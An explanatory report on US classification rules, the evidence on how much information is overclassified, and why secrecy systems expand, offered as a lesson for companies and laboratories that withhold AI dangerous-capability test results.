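# Overclassification and the growth of government secrecy as a warning for withheld AI risk findings

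## How does government classification work, and what counts as overclassification?

Classification is the formal marking of government information as secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States, written rules set who may classify information, on what grounds, and for how long. Overclassification occurs when officials fail to follow those rules and classify information that does not qualify, classify it at too high a level, or keep it classified for too long.

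The American record is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies and government laboratories now test AI models for dangerous abilities and keep some of the results from the public. American officials have been deciding since the 1940s which facts are too dangerous to release, and outsiders can check how well they decided because many old secrets eventually come out.

### Where the rules come from

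Presidents have written most of the classification rules through executive orders, which are binding instructions to federal agencies. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first one on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The current order, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), replaced a 1995 Clinton order and its later amendments.

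The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises how agencies carry out the order. It issues binding directives, reviews agencies' programs and reports to the president at least once a year. Its director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, although the agency can appeal to the president. The order was still in force in late 2026. That August, the director described it in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the classification rules, and none of the notices on ISOO's list, the latest from November 4, announces an amendment or a successor.

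New presidents have changed the wording of the classification rules more than the range of information they cover. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, compares the presidential orders from 1978 onward and notes only slight differences in the kinds of information that officials could make secret. Congress created the twelve-member commission, formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, to study how the government keeps and releases secrets. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York chaired it, and its members included John Deutch, who had recently run the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

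Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept in place the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. It was the first American statute to set up a program for restricting the spread of information, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The 1954 version covers Restricted Data, which it defines as data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information that fits this definition is secret from its origin, or "born classified", without any official having to decide that it is. The Department of Energy told the Moynihan Commission that this law accounted for 80 to 90 percent of its classification decisions. These records are not declassified automatically with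 age, since the department must review each document before release.

### The three levels and the people who apply them

Outside the nuclear field, an official may make information secret only when all four conditions in the Obama administration's order are met. The official must have original classification authority, which the president, the vice president and agency heads hold by office and others receive in writing. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must concern one of eight subjects, including military plans, intelligence activities, foreign relations and the weak points of systems that matter to national security. Finally, the official must reasonably expect that unauthorized release could damage U.S. national defense or foreign relations, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

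Information is classified as Confidential if its release could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Only this wording separates the levels, and the Moynihan Commission acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree about where a given document belongs. In the figures the Commission cited, 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

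To read a classified document, a person must have a security clearance at the right level and must also need the information for official work, a condition known as need-to-know. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies run special access programs with stricter rules on top of the three levels.

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information is secret. Most people who mark documents never make that decision. They practice derivative classification, which means marking a new document secret because it repeats or draws on information that someone else has already classified. Under the Obama administration's order, they need no classification authority of their own. They work from the markings on the source document or from a classification guide, an agency's list of the secret facts about a subject, with the level and duration of classification for each. They must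 respect the original decision and carry its markings forward, so a doubtful first decision can spread into many later documents whose writers followed the rules.

### What officials may not classify

The order also limits the power it grants. Officials must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and they must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. They also may not make or keep information secret to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection.

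That ban is hard to apply because it depends on motive. An official who classifies the file on a failed operation because it would embarrass the agency breaks the rule, but one who classifies the same file because it names an informant does not, even if the embarrassing facts are hidden too. Outsiders who cannot read the file cannot tell which motive the official had.

The executive branch is mainly responsible for enforcing its own classification rules. The Obama administration's order sets penalties, from a reprimand to dismissal, for knowingly, willfully or negligently classifying information in violation of the order, and it lists them with the penalties for leaking. People with authorized access to a document may challenge its classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution for doing so. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. In exceptional cases,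 it lets a senior official declassify information that still meets the standard for secrecy because the public interest in knowing it outweighs the expected damage.

### One memo from first marking to release

In an invented example, an engineer at the Department of Defense writes a four-page memo in May 2012 about a warning radar that loses track of low-flying aircraft in heavy rain. She believes this fault should be secret but has no authority to classify it, so she protects the memo and sends it to an office with that authority. The office has 30 days to decide whether to classify the memo.

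The official who receives the memo classifies it as Secret because it reveals a vulnerability in a defense system. He marks it with the level, his name and position, his office, the reason and a date for declassification. He also marks each portion separately, so the paragraphs about the fault are secret and the one about the price of spare parts is not. Instead of a date, he could name an event, such as the completion of repairs. If he cannot settle on a date or event, the default is ten years, and he may go up to 25 if he thinks the information will stay sensitive that long. He picks 25 years, so the memo is due to stay classified until May 2037.

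A year later a budget officer prepares a briefing and copies in one paragraph from the memo and another from a Secret report that expires in 2038. A document that combines sources takes the longest classification period among them. The paragraph about the radar is now secret until 2037 in the memo and until 2038 in the briefing, though nobody decided it needed the extra time.

In 2016 technicians repair the radar. The information no longer meets the standard for classification, and the Obama administration's order requires declassification as soon as that happens, but somebody has to notice. A colleague with access could challenge the marking. A member of the public could request a mandatory declassification review, provided the request describes the memo well enough for staff to find it. Under the procedures in ISOO (2026), the requester can appeal if the agency refuses or gives no initial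 decision within a year.

The last such appeal goes to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), made up of senior officials who represent the Justice, Defense and State departments, the National Archives, the National Security Advisor and the Director of National Intelligence. The panel also rules on agencies' requests to keep records secret past the usual deadline, and only the president can overturn its decisions. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals awaiting a decision in August 2026.

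If the memo turns out to be historically important, a member of Congress could also ask the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) to consider it for release. Congress created the board in 2000 to advise the president, senior officials and Congress on classification and on public access to historically valuable records, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The president appoints five of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint the other four. The board can recommend a release but cannot order one.

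Suppose nobody asks. The memo then depends on automatic declassification, the rule that records of permanent historical value lose their secret status at 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Several things can still hold it back:

- The Department of Defense may seek an exemption on one of nine grounds, for instance that a newer radar has inherited the fault and the memo would reveal a current vulnerability. It must give notice at least a year ahead, and ISCAP can refuse. An exempt record ordinarily stays secret for no more than 50 years, which here means 2062, although narrower exemptions can carry some information past that point.
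- One paragraph may repeat a CIA report on foreign aircraft. The CIA then has an equity, meaning a claim to a say before anyone releases the record. The National Declassification Center, which coordinates these reviews at the National Archives, refers the memo to the CIA, and the claim lapses if no final answer comes within a year.
- Archivists may hold the memo in a block of files that the rules treat as a unit. The 25 years then run from the newest paper in the block. If that paper dates from 2018, the memo waits until the end of 2043.

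Once declassified, the memo is no longer a national security secret, but the government may still withhold parts of it under other laws, such as privacy laws.

### Overclassification and secrecy creep

In testimony to a Senate committee, Goitein (2023), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, described three forms of overclassification, which the memo can also illustrate. If the manufacturer had already described the fault in a public manual and releasing the memo could do no further damage, the memo should not have been classified at all. If release could cause serious damage but not exceptionally grave damage, a Top Secret marking would be too high. If the memo stayed secret after technicians had repaired the radar and nothing else in it needed protection, it would be classified for too long.

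Overclassification has no settled legal meaning. Congress passed a law to reduce it and required the inspectors general, the agencies' internal auditors, to check how well their agencies followed the classification rules. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that it was unclear what the law was supposed to reduce. The auditors had to ask the Information Security Oversight Office for a working definition, and it gave them one based on whether information meets the standards for classification. An auditor who counts only documents that should never have been classified will find less overclassification than one who also counts documents classified at the wrong level or overdue for release. Classification decisions are judged by what harm an official could reasonably expect at the time, so a secret that later proves harmless was not necessarily a mistake.

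Secrecy creep is the gradual spread of secrecy rules to more information, more people and longer periods than the original reason required. Unlike overclassification, which is a fault in a particular decision, creep can build up through decisions that each look defensible, as when the budget officer's briefing added a year to the radar paragraph. The Moynihan Commission described a larger case, which began with a 1947 law that told the head of American intelligence to protect "intelligence sources and methods". Neither that law nor the later executive orders defined the phrase, and agencies used it to justify classifying information only indirectly linked to any source or method. They sometimes classified material from books, newspapers and public broadcasts, arguing that even this could reveal how analysts reach their conclusions.

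### AI capability evaluations

An AI capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Testers might give a model technical questions about a pathogen, or a practice network with a hidden flaw, and record how far it gets. A withheld risk finding is a result about a model's dangers that its holder keeps, wholly or partly, from the public. A company might announce that a model passed a danger threshold but not which tasks it completed, or it might publish nothing. Withholding can be justified, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself help someone build one. Researchers call a risk that arises from spreading true information an information hazard. Withholding a finding differs from classifying it, because the Obama administration's order applies only to information that the government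 owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company that keeps its own test results private needs no official's approval, and it is not bound by the order's rule on doubt, its ban on hiding error or its 25-year limit. Officials can classify a federal laboratory's results, but only if the results meet the same four conditions as the radar memo.

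## How much information is classified without need?

Nobody has measured what share of American classified information fails to meet the official standard for classification. Measuring it properly would require having several reviewers with clearances assess each document in a random sample, then comparing their answers with the markings. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) found no controlled experiment on how much officials agree about what to classify. Published estimates rely instead on the impressions of people who work with secrets, audits of small samples, the outcomes of appeals, and statistical analysis of released documents. They range from almost nothing to 90 percent, partly because they measure different things.

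### The missing totals

The total volume of secrets is uncertain too. ISOO collected yearly figures from the agencies for decades. New classification actions had dropped to about 3 million a year by the mid-1990s, an all-time low according to *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997). The Washington Times (2004) reported 14 million for 2003.

Original classification, by contrast, has declined. In 2004 about 4,000 people had the authority to do it. By fiscal year 2011 the number was 2,362, then the lowest on record, and agencies reported 43 percent less original classification than the year before, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). These declines do not necessarily mean fewer secret documents, because the figures leave out derivative classification.

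The agencies also disagreed about what to count and used different estimation methods. In 2013, inspectors general at 10 of 13 agencies found faults in the figures their agencies sent to ISOO, and 7 still found them in 2016, according to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019). E-mail made the figures even less reliable. One Energy Department system automatically marked every message at the highest level the system allowed, regardless of content.

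At a public forum in November 2019, staff of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) conceded that the data were "not always accurate or useful" and that the office had to rethink what it collected, according to slides in the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). ISOO's newest annual report, *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), contains no count of classification decisions, but it puts the number of people with original classification authority at 1,661. It also describes an agency that had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, most of which turned out to be e-mail replies and forwards.

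Official figures therefore no longer show whether the volume of secrets is rising. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that classified information had increased significantly over 50 years, "whether properly or not" (quoted in Klein, 2024, *AI and Declassification*).

The cost figures are no more certain. Souza and colleagues put spending on protecting classified information at more than $16 billion in 2015, up $4.5 billion in two years. That increase was more than ten times the budget of the National Archives. Agencies reported costs for security clearance investigations, which are part of that spending, of $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether these changes reflected differences in spending or in accounting.

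### Insiders' estimates

The most quoted estimates come from a House subcommittee hearing on August 24, 2004. Its chairman, Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican, asked the witnesses whether overclassification was closer to 10 percent or 90 percent. Carol Haave, the deputy undersecretary of defense for counterintelligence and security, first said that she did not know. When Shays pressed her, she replied, "How about if I say 50-50?", according to Secrecy News' *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004). She called the problem extensive but attributed it to caution about military operations, not a wish to hide anything. J. William Leonard, who then ran ISOO, put the figure at "almost even beyond 50-50" for decisions that involve judgment, as quoted in Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004).

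Haave gave her round number to a chairman who would not accept "I don't know", but others soon repeated it with more certainty. A Secrecy News headline gave it as half of all secrets, though the article said "may be". By March 2005 the National Security Archive (2005), a private group that obtains and publishes declassified records, was telling Congress that she had "confessed" that 50 percent of the Pentagon's information was overclassified.

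William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, gave the hearing a more useful answer because he distinguished between kinds of information and how old it was. He agreed that officials wrongly classified perhaps 10 percent or less of the information about advanced weapons at the outset, but said the figure could approach 90 percent as technology advanced and the markings stayed in place. He thought about 80 percent of the initial decisions on intelligence sources and methods were right. He believed officials overclassified analysts' conclusions quite heavily because they feared a conclusion would reveal its source. Shays leaned toward 90 percent, judging by the military briefing slides he had seen.

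The main reason to take these people seriously is that they had read secrets that outside critics had not. Haave and Leonard also had some reason to defend the system they helped run, so their admissions carry more weight than the same estimate from a campaigner. But each had seen only part of what was classified, and absurd cases are easy to remember. The National Security Archive had given the hearing a collection of documents that included a mention of General Pinochet's taste for scotch and pisco sours, and a joke about a terrorist attack on Santa Claus. Those documents show that officials sometimes classify trivia, but not how often they do.

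### What the auditors found

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to examine classified documents, and their figures are much lower. In 2013 the Pentagon's inspectors checked 220 classified documents and found errors in 70 percent of them. Most were clerical, such as a missing name or a citation of a superseded order. Only 23 documents, about 10 percent, were misclassified or overclassified.

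Other inspectors found less overclassification, according to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. At the State Department, 1 of 34 documents was overclassified, because its writer had copied the markings from an earlier telegram but none of its secret content. The Energy Department's inspectors reviewed 232 documents and e-mails in 2016 and found 17 with major errors, a category that covered both overclassification and wrong declassification instructions. Inspectors at the Department of Transportation estimated overclassification at 7.5 percent in one component and 3.5 percent in another. At the US Agency for International Development, none of 21 documents was overclassified, although only 5 were marked correctly.

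Some of these samples are too small to support firm conclusions. If a tenth of an agency's documents were overclassified, a random sample of 21 would still contain none of them about one time in nine. The CIA was not among the 13 agencies, and six of the 13 inspectors general did not address overclassification in 2013.

The larger weakness is that auditors check whether a document's Secret marking matches its source or the agency's classification guide. If the guide lists something that no longer needs protection, every document that follows the guide passes. The budget officer's briefing, with its paragraph on the repaired radar, would pass too. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* made this complaint about the Pentagon review, which dealt mainly with classification procedures and hardly examined what information was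 being classified.

Inspectors can also defer to the agency on whether information needs to be classified. At the Environmental Protection Agency, they found a scientific report that acknowledged doubt about whether releasing some of its data would threaten national security. Significant doubt should have kept those data unclassified. The agency's security office explained the threat, and the inspectors accepted the explanation.

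The interviews suggest more error than the document checks found. Sixty percent of 129 Pentagon employees who mark documents had seen similar information classified at different levels, which suggests that at least one of the markings was wrong. Officials in several parts of the Justice Department told inspectors that when in doubt they would most likely classify, although the rule is not to classify in that case.

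Inspections by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) do not show how much information is classified without need. In fiscal year 2024, its staff reviewed 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 percent of them, most commonly a missing list of sources. The inspectors check for overclassification, but ISOO published no separate rate for it.

### Why appeals mislead

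The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) has overruled agencies far more often than auditors have faulted them. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) credits the panel with correcting "endemic over-classification" and reports that it released additional information from more than 1,800 of some 2,400 documents. The table below starts with early tallies from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) and ISCAP. The total to 2011 comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, the figures to 2019 from the forum slides, and the last row from ISOO's newest report.

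| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First years, from May 1996 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| May 1996 to December 2002 | 355 | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| May 1996 to 2011 | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 alone | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 alone | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
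| Fiscal year 2024 alone | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The 1996 to 2019 row covers only refusals that requesters chose to appeal, so it doesn't show that three quarters of all secrets are overclassified. Suppose an agency withholds 1,000 records, of which 200 are overclassified. Requesters appeal the 50 refusals that look weakest, and 35 of those records turn out to be overclassified. A panel that made no mistakes would reverse the agency in 70 percent of appeals, although only 20 percent of all the withheld records are overclassified. Among the 950 records that nobody appealed, 165 are overclassified, or about 17 percent.

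The appeals alone would show only that at least 35 of the 1,000 records were overclassified and at least 15 were not, so the true rate could be anything from 3.5 to 98.5 percent. In reality, the appealed fraction is far smaller than 50 in 1,000. The panel's 3,168 documents over more than two decades amount to about one for every 4,400 items the government classified in 2003 alone.

The people who appeal are not a random sample either. Three researchers received decisions on 412 documents between 2015 and 2019, and the panel released 363 of them (88 percent) at least in part, perhaps because the researchers were good at spotting weak refusals.

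Most of the documents in these cases were also more than 25 years old, at least in the panel's early years. In fiscal year 2024 the panel released in full a set of records from the Kennedy presidential library on American involvement in Laos in 1961, all of which had been entirely secret. The decision shows that the records no longer needed protection after six decades, but not whether they needed it in 1961. A release "in part" is even weaker evidence of needless classification, since the panel may release one paragraph and confirm that the rest is properly secret.

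The rate also varies in ways that are hard to tie to agencies' habits. The panel upheld agencies on 41 percent of documents between 2003 and 2011 but on only 19 percent between 2011 and 2019, calculated from the differences between the table's totals. Agencies may have become worse at judging their own records, but a different mix of requests or different panel members could also explain the drop. The appeals do show that agencies often fight to withhold records that a panel of senior officials, with full access to them, is willing to release.

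### A million diplomatic cables

Souza and colleagues tried to avoid the selection problem by using nearly all the available records, about a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 that are now at the National Archives. Each cable has its original marking of Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. They tested whether a computer could predict the marking from what an official would have known before sending the cable. The inputs were the words of the message, the sender and recipient, the subject line, the office responsible, and the department's subject tags and keywords.

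The researchers tried twelve statistical models and combined the best seven, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. They trained the combination on two thirds of the cables and tested it on the rest, rotating which third they held out. It identified 90 percent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives, meaning cables it flagged as classified that were not. Message text was the most useful input. Sender and recipient alone were enough to identify 95 percent of the restricted cables, but a third of the cables flagged that way were false alarms. The models had the most trouble with cables marked Limited Official Use, a marking that had no official definition.

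The result is evidence against the view that officials classify almost at random. It does not show that they classify correctly, because the model learned from their markings. If diplomats had needlessly classified every cable about arms talks, the model would have learned to do the same, and each match would have counted as a success. The same limit applies to the system the State Department later trained on its reviewers' past decisions. Klein reports that this system had processed more than 450,000 cables by August 2024.

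The sample also has gaps. It contains no Top Secret cables, and the researchers had descriptive data but no text for 410,539 cables that the government still withheld, many of them for privacy reasons. Electronic text was also missing for 22 percent of Secret messages, compared with 6.5 percent of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use.

Among the cables on which the model and officials disagreed, Souza and colleagues found many examples of overclassification and underclassification. They give no rate for either, and the cases they describe in detail are mostly underclassification. Hundreds of cables appeared in the database as unclassified although their own text showed that they had been confidential. Washington received some cables as Secret and sent them on to another post as unclassified, including a report of what Lebanese Christian leaders had said about ceasefire talks.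 One unclassified cable relayed what a confidential informant had told American diplomats in Cyprus about the kidnapping of the president's son. Experts with clearances told the researchers that such cables would have been highly sensitive at the time.

### The range the evidence supports

A reasonable estimate is that between 5 and 50 percent of new classified documents should not carry the marking they have. The lower figure comes from the audits, which probably understate the problem because they do not question the classification guides. The upper figure comes from Haave and Leonard, who based it on experience, not a count. The 90 percent figure for newly classified material rests only on one congressman's impression. The share is probably higher for records several decades old because, as Crowell explained, the need for secrecy lapses while the marking stays. The appeals are consistent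 with that view but cannot be used to estimate the share.

Officials also fail to classify some information that should be classified. After Hillary Clinton left the State Department, reviewers examined e-mail from the private server she had used as secretary of state and judged 6.9 percent of it to be classified. Souza and colleagues treat this as an accidental test of whether officials agree on what is classified. They consider the test incomplete because nobody checked how much Clinton and her aides had overclassified on the secure system, or how often the rest of the department made the same mistake. The Energy Department's 2016 sample contained no underclassified documents. Without both error rates for the same set of documents, it is impossible to tell whether an agency that classifies less has become more accurate or has only replaced overclassification with underclassification.

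## Why do secrecy systems expand?

Officials can make the mistake of classifying harmless information or of releasing dangerous information. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a Brennan Center study, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) argue that officials' incentives favor the first mistake. They name five pressures toward classification: a culture of secrecy inside agencies, the wish to hide misconduct, the convenience of acting without Congress or the public, fear of punishment for a release, and lack of time. They found almost nothing discouraging overclassification. Classifying takes little effort, agencies rarely hold anyone to account for overdoing it, training neglects the limits on secrecy, and nobody gains by challenging a colleague's marking.

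The study draws on half a century of official inquiries, conversations with current and former officials, and documented cases. It does not measure how much each pressure contributes.

### Unequal penalties

Suppose an official has written a report on a military supply depot, and releasing it has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. If it does, the official expects to lose $100,000 through a ruined career. Leaving the report unmarked therefore means an expected loss of 0.001 × $100,000 = $100, while marking it as classified takes $1 worth of effort, so the official marks it.

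The same calculation for society favors release. The harm would cost $1,000,000 and has a probability of 0.001, so the expected harm is 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. The report is worth $5,000 to the public, perhaps because it would help outsiders find waste. Release would leave society $4,000 better off on average, but the official gets none of that gain.

With these figures, the official will classify any report with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, because above that point the expected personal loss exceeds the dollar of effort. Society should want secrecy only when the chance is above 1 in 200, when the expected harm exceeds the $5,000 of public value. Between those two points, a careful and honest official classifies reports that the public would be better off having.

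Reducing the punishment for releases would not change much. If the official stood to lose $10,000 instead of $100,000, the expected loss from releasing the report would be $10, still ten times the $1 of effort needed to mark it secret. A penalty for needless secrecy could change the decision. With a 1 percent chance of detection, a $10,000 fine would raise the expected cost of marking the report from $1 to $101. The official would then release it, because the expected loss from release under the original $100,000 penalty is $100.

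The figures are invented, but official inquiries have repeatedly described the imbalance. In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge reported that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for letting sensitive information out but rarely for protecting too much. A House subcommittee reached the same conclusion in 1958, as did the 9/11 Commission in 2004.

An order that President Kennedy signed in 1961 provided penalties only for unauthorized disclosure, not for overclassification, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the classification rules. Nixon's 1972 order added reprimands for officials who repeatedly classified without need, and later presidents added suspension and dismissal. But Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for overclassifying. Agencies were also poorly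 equipped to detect overclassification. When the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) visited 18 agencies in fiscal year 2005, seven had no self-inspection program, and the programs at seven others did not include reviews of classified documents.

The penalty for disclosure may be smaller than the model assumes, at least for senior people. *Secrecy*, the history appended to the Moynihan Commission's report, claims that by the 1990s officials ranked deputy assistant secretary or higher faced no sanctions for leaking. It also records that the first conviction under the 1917 Espionage Act for giving secrets to the press came more than 65 years after Congress passed the law. The imbalance may therefore mainly affect junior staff, for whom "the rule is stamp, stamp, stamp," as Moynihan wrote in his *Chairman's Foreword* to the same report.

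The model probably overstates the effort of classifying, which makes its conclusion stronger. An official who wants to leave a document unclassified must first check that nothing in it is sensitive, and that can take longer than marking it. Former officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that, under deadline, they classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision. Many classified computer systems also offer a default marking in a drop-down menu. When classifying saves time, even a tiny risk of punishment for leaving a document unclassified is enough to make an official classify it.

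The model leaves out officials who sincerely believe a harmless document is dangerous and will classify it whatever the penalties are. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), the Federation of American Scientists' review of the Brennan Center study, raised a related doubt, calling it "not self-evident" that officials would classify less if they had to explain each decision in writing.

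### Copying

Derivative classification extends an official's original decision to every document that draws on the secret. If each classified document led to two new ones every year, a single decision would result in 243 classified documents after five years, with no further original decisions. Goitein and Shapiro calculated from agency reports that there were about 340 derivative decisions for each original one in fiscal year 2010.

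Derivative classification, in which people copy existing markings into new documents, also increases the number of people who can do it. As more documents carry markings, more jobs require a security clearance, and almost anyone with a clearance may have to classify documents this way. By 2009, more than 2.4 million people held clearances.

The government made 21,871 original and 374,244 derivative Top Secret designations in 1995. Moynihan added the two figures and asked whether the government could really have created some 400,000 secrets that year. It did not, because a derivative marking normally repeats a secret that already exists. But each extra copy needs secure storage (in 1993 the government paid an average of $2,160 for a secure filing cabinet and $174 for an ordinary one) and may eventually need its own review before release.

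Some derivative decisions create new secrets in practice because the classification guide leaves so much to judgment. Goitein and Shapiro quote a State Department guide that called for secrecy when release might start or reopen a dispute, "inflame emotions," or otherwise harm American interests. Someone who applies that wording to a cable about a border dispute has to predict how foreign readers will feel. The order treats this person as a copyist with no authority to decide what is secret, but applying the guide requires them to decide.

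Presidents have tried to limit secrecy by cutting the number of officials with original classification authority. This does nothing to restrain derivative classifiers, who carry existing classifications into new documents, and it has not always restrained the remaining original classifiers either. ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President* counted 6,721 people with original authority, then a record low, while their decisions rose 66 percent in a year to about 2 million.

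### Vague categories

Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on secrecy, puts more of the blame on the classification standard itself in *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (2013). He points out that the Obama administration's order defines "damage" simply as harm and "national security" as the national defense or foreign relations. Nixon's order had given examples of the damage that justified a Top Secret marking, such as armed hostilities against the United States, but later orders dropped them. Far more documents could cause some unspecified harm to foreign relations than could cause a war. A 2008 study by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that the intelligence agencies had no common understanding of what the three levels of damage meant.

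The phrase "intelligence sources and methods" is similarly open to interpretation. A report on troop movements might reveal that an American satellite had photographed the area. The phrase could be read narrowly, to protect facts about what the satellite can see, or broadly, to protect every report that used a satellite photograph. An official who takes the narrow reading and turns out to be wrong may face punishment, while one who takes the broad reading almost never does. The broad reading is therefore safer for officials, and others copy it once it is in a classification guide or a source document, so the category is more likely to grow than to shrink.

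Officials applying the same standard can reach opposite decisions about the same fact within a single document. In a 2004 Senate Intelligence Committee report, they blacked out the price that Iraqi agents agreed to pay for each of a batch of aluminum tubes, but left it visible nine pages later as $17.50.

The total size of the intelligence budget is a more important example. A Senate committee under Frank Church concluded in 1976 that publishing the total would not damage national security. The director of central intelligence released it in 1997, under pressure from a lawsuit, and again in 1998. When someone requested the 1999 figures, George Tenet, then the director, declared under oath that releasing them would cause damage, and a federal court accepted his argument. The legal standard had not changed. This time the requester also wanted the amount the president had requested, which gave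 the agency a new objection, but Tenet's declaration also covered the total appropriation.

Goitein and Shapiro think rewriting the criteria would achieve little while officials ignore the existing ones. Aftergood thinks no wording could settle every case, so bureaucratic interest and public controversy will influence the cases it leaves open. The two views are compatible, since criteria help only if they are specific enough to enforce and someone enforces them.

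### Secrets as bargaining power

The German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, argued that officials keep secrets partly to stay powerful. He wrote that bureaucracy invented the official secret and that "nothing is so fanatically defended by the bureaucracy" (translation from Harper's *Weber*). Weber accepted that some secrecy serves a practical purpose, but he thought officials extended it far beyond that because a poorly informed parliament is weak and critics cannot attack what they cannot see.

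Weber was writing about officials facing a parliament. Moynihan extended the idea to rivalry between offices, in which "the Government becomes a market." An office that holds a report can trade it for another office's report or for a place in a meeting. The report is most valuable while nobody else can get it, so the office has a reason to classify it at a higher level or restrict the list of readers. Offices left off the list have a reason to gather secrets of their own. Moynihan believed that competing organizations come to resemble each other, and complained that "half the buildings in Washington have an intelligence bureau tucked away somewhere."

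Individuals can also gain from secrecy. A retired intelligence official told a journalist that a classification marking kept a paper from sinking to the bottom of a busy reader's pile and raised its author's standing. A general told one expert on secrecy that he read only material marked Top Secret.

Most of the evidence that officials classify information to protect their turf is testimony. Former intelligence officers told the Washington Post that the CIA had moved some material to a higher classification level so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not read it. A national security official from the Reagan administration guessed that protecting turf explained as much as 90 percent of classification. But other insiders quoted by Goitein and Shapiro attributed most classification to a desire to avoid embarrassment, so at least one of these guesses must be wrong.

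Even with the files open, it can be hard to tell whether officials withheld a secret to gain power or to protect it, and sometimes insiders cannot tell either. During the 1940s, US Army codebreakers began reading Soviet intelligence messages in a project later called VENONA. The Army shared the results with the FBI, but the CIA did not learn of the project until 1952. Moynihan saw this as officials gaining power by withholding secrets. *Secrecy*, in the report of Moynihan's commission, calls the Army and the FBI "appropriately cautious," because the messages showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor.

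### Secrecy as regulation

Moynihan argued that secrecy is a form of government regulation. Most regulations govern what citizens must do, and the government has to publish them. The Federal Register, the daily gazette of federal rules, began publication in 1936, and since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act has let people challenge a regulation in court. Secrecy governs what citizens may know, and the government does not tell them which facts it has withheld. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), he called secrecy "the ultimate mode of regulation" because citizens do not even know that they are being regulated.

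Excess secrecy meets little resistance because the people who would use the withheld information don't know it exists. A factory owner who has to follow a pointless safety rule knows about the rule, can work out what it costs, and can complain to a member of Congress. The people who would have used the report on the supply depot lose $5,000 worth of information without knowing it. They never complain, so the official who classified the report hears only from superiors worried about leaks.

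The comparison has limits. Presidents publish most of their classification orders, and for decades ISOO published estimates of how much agencies classified, so outsiders could know the rules and something about the volume of secrets, though not their contents. The rules also apply mainly to officials and contractors. Truman's 1951 order only "requested" that ordinary citizens observe its standards, according to the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10290*. In 1957 a congressional commission proposed punishing journalists for publishing classified information, but the proposal was not adopted.

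Excess secrecy is hidden from outsiders who would have reason to object, and few people with clearances use their right to challenge it formally because most have little reason to. In fiscal year 2010 they brought 722 challenges, compared with nearly 77 million classification decisions. Goitein and Shapiro blame peer pressure, the lack of any reward, and many staff not knowing they may object. The number had risen to 954 by 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), but more than half came from a single military command and only one from the Justice Department.

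### From the Espionage Act to the years after 2001

Moynihan traced the American system to the spring of 1917. On April 2, President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany, and on June 15 he signed the Espionage Act. German agents had blown up a munitions depot in New York harbor the year before, and the government feared disloyalty among immigrants. Congress had removed a section from the bill that would have allowed press censorship. Around the same time, according to *Secrecy*, the American military adopted a three-level system of markings from the British forces in France.

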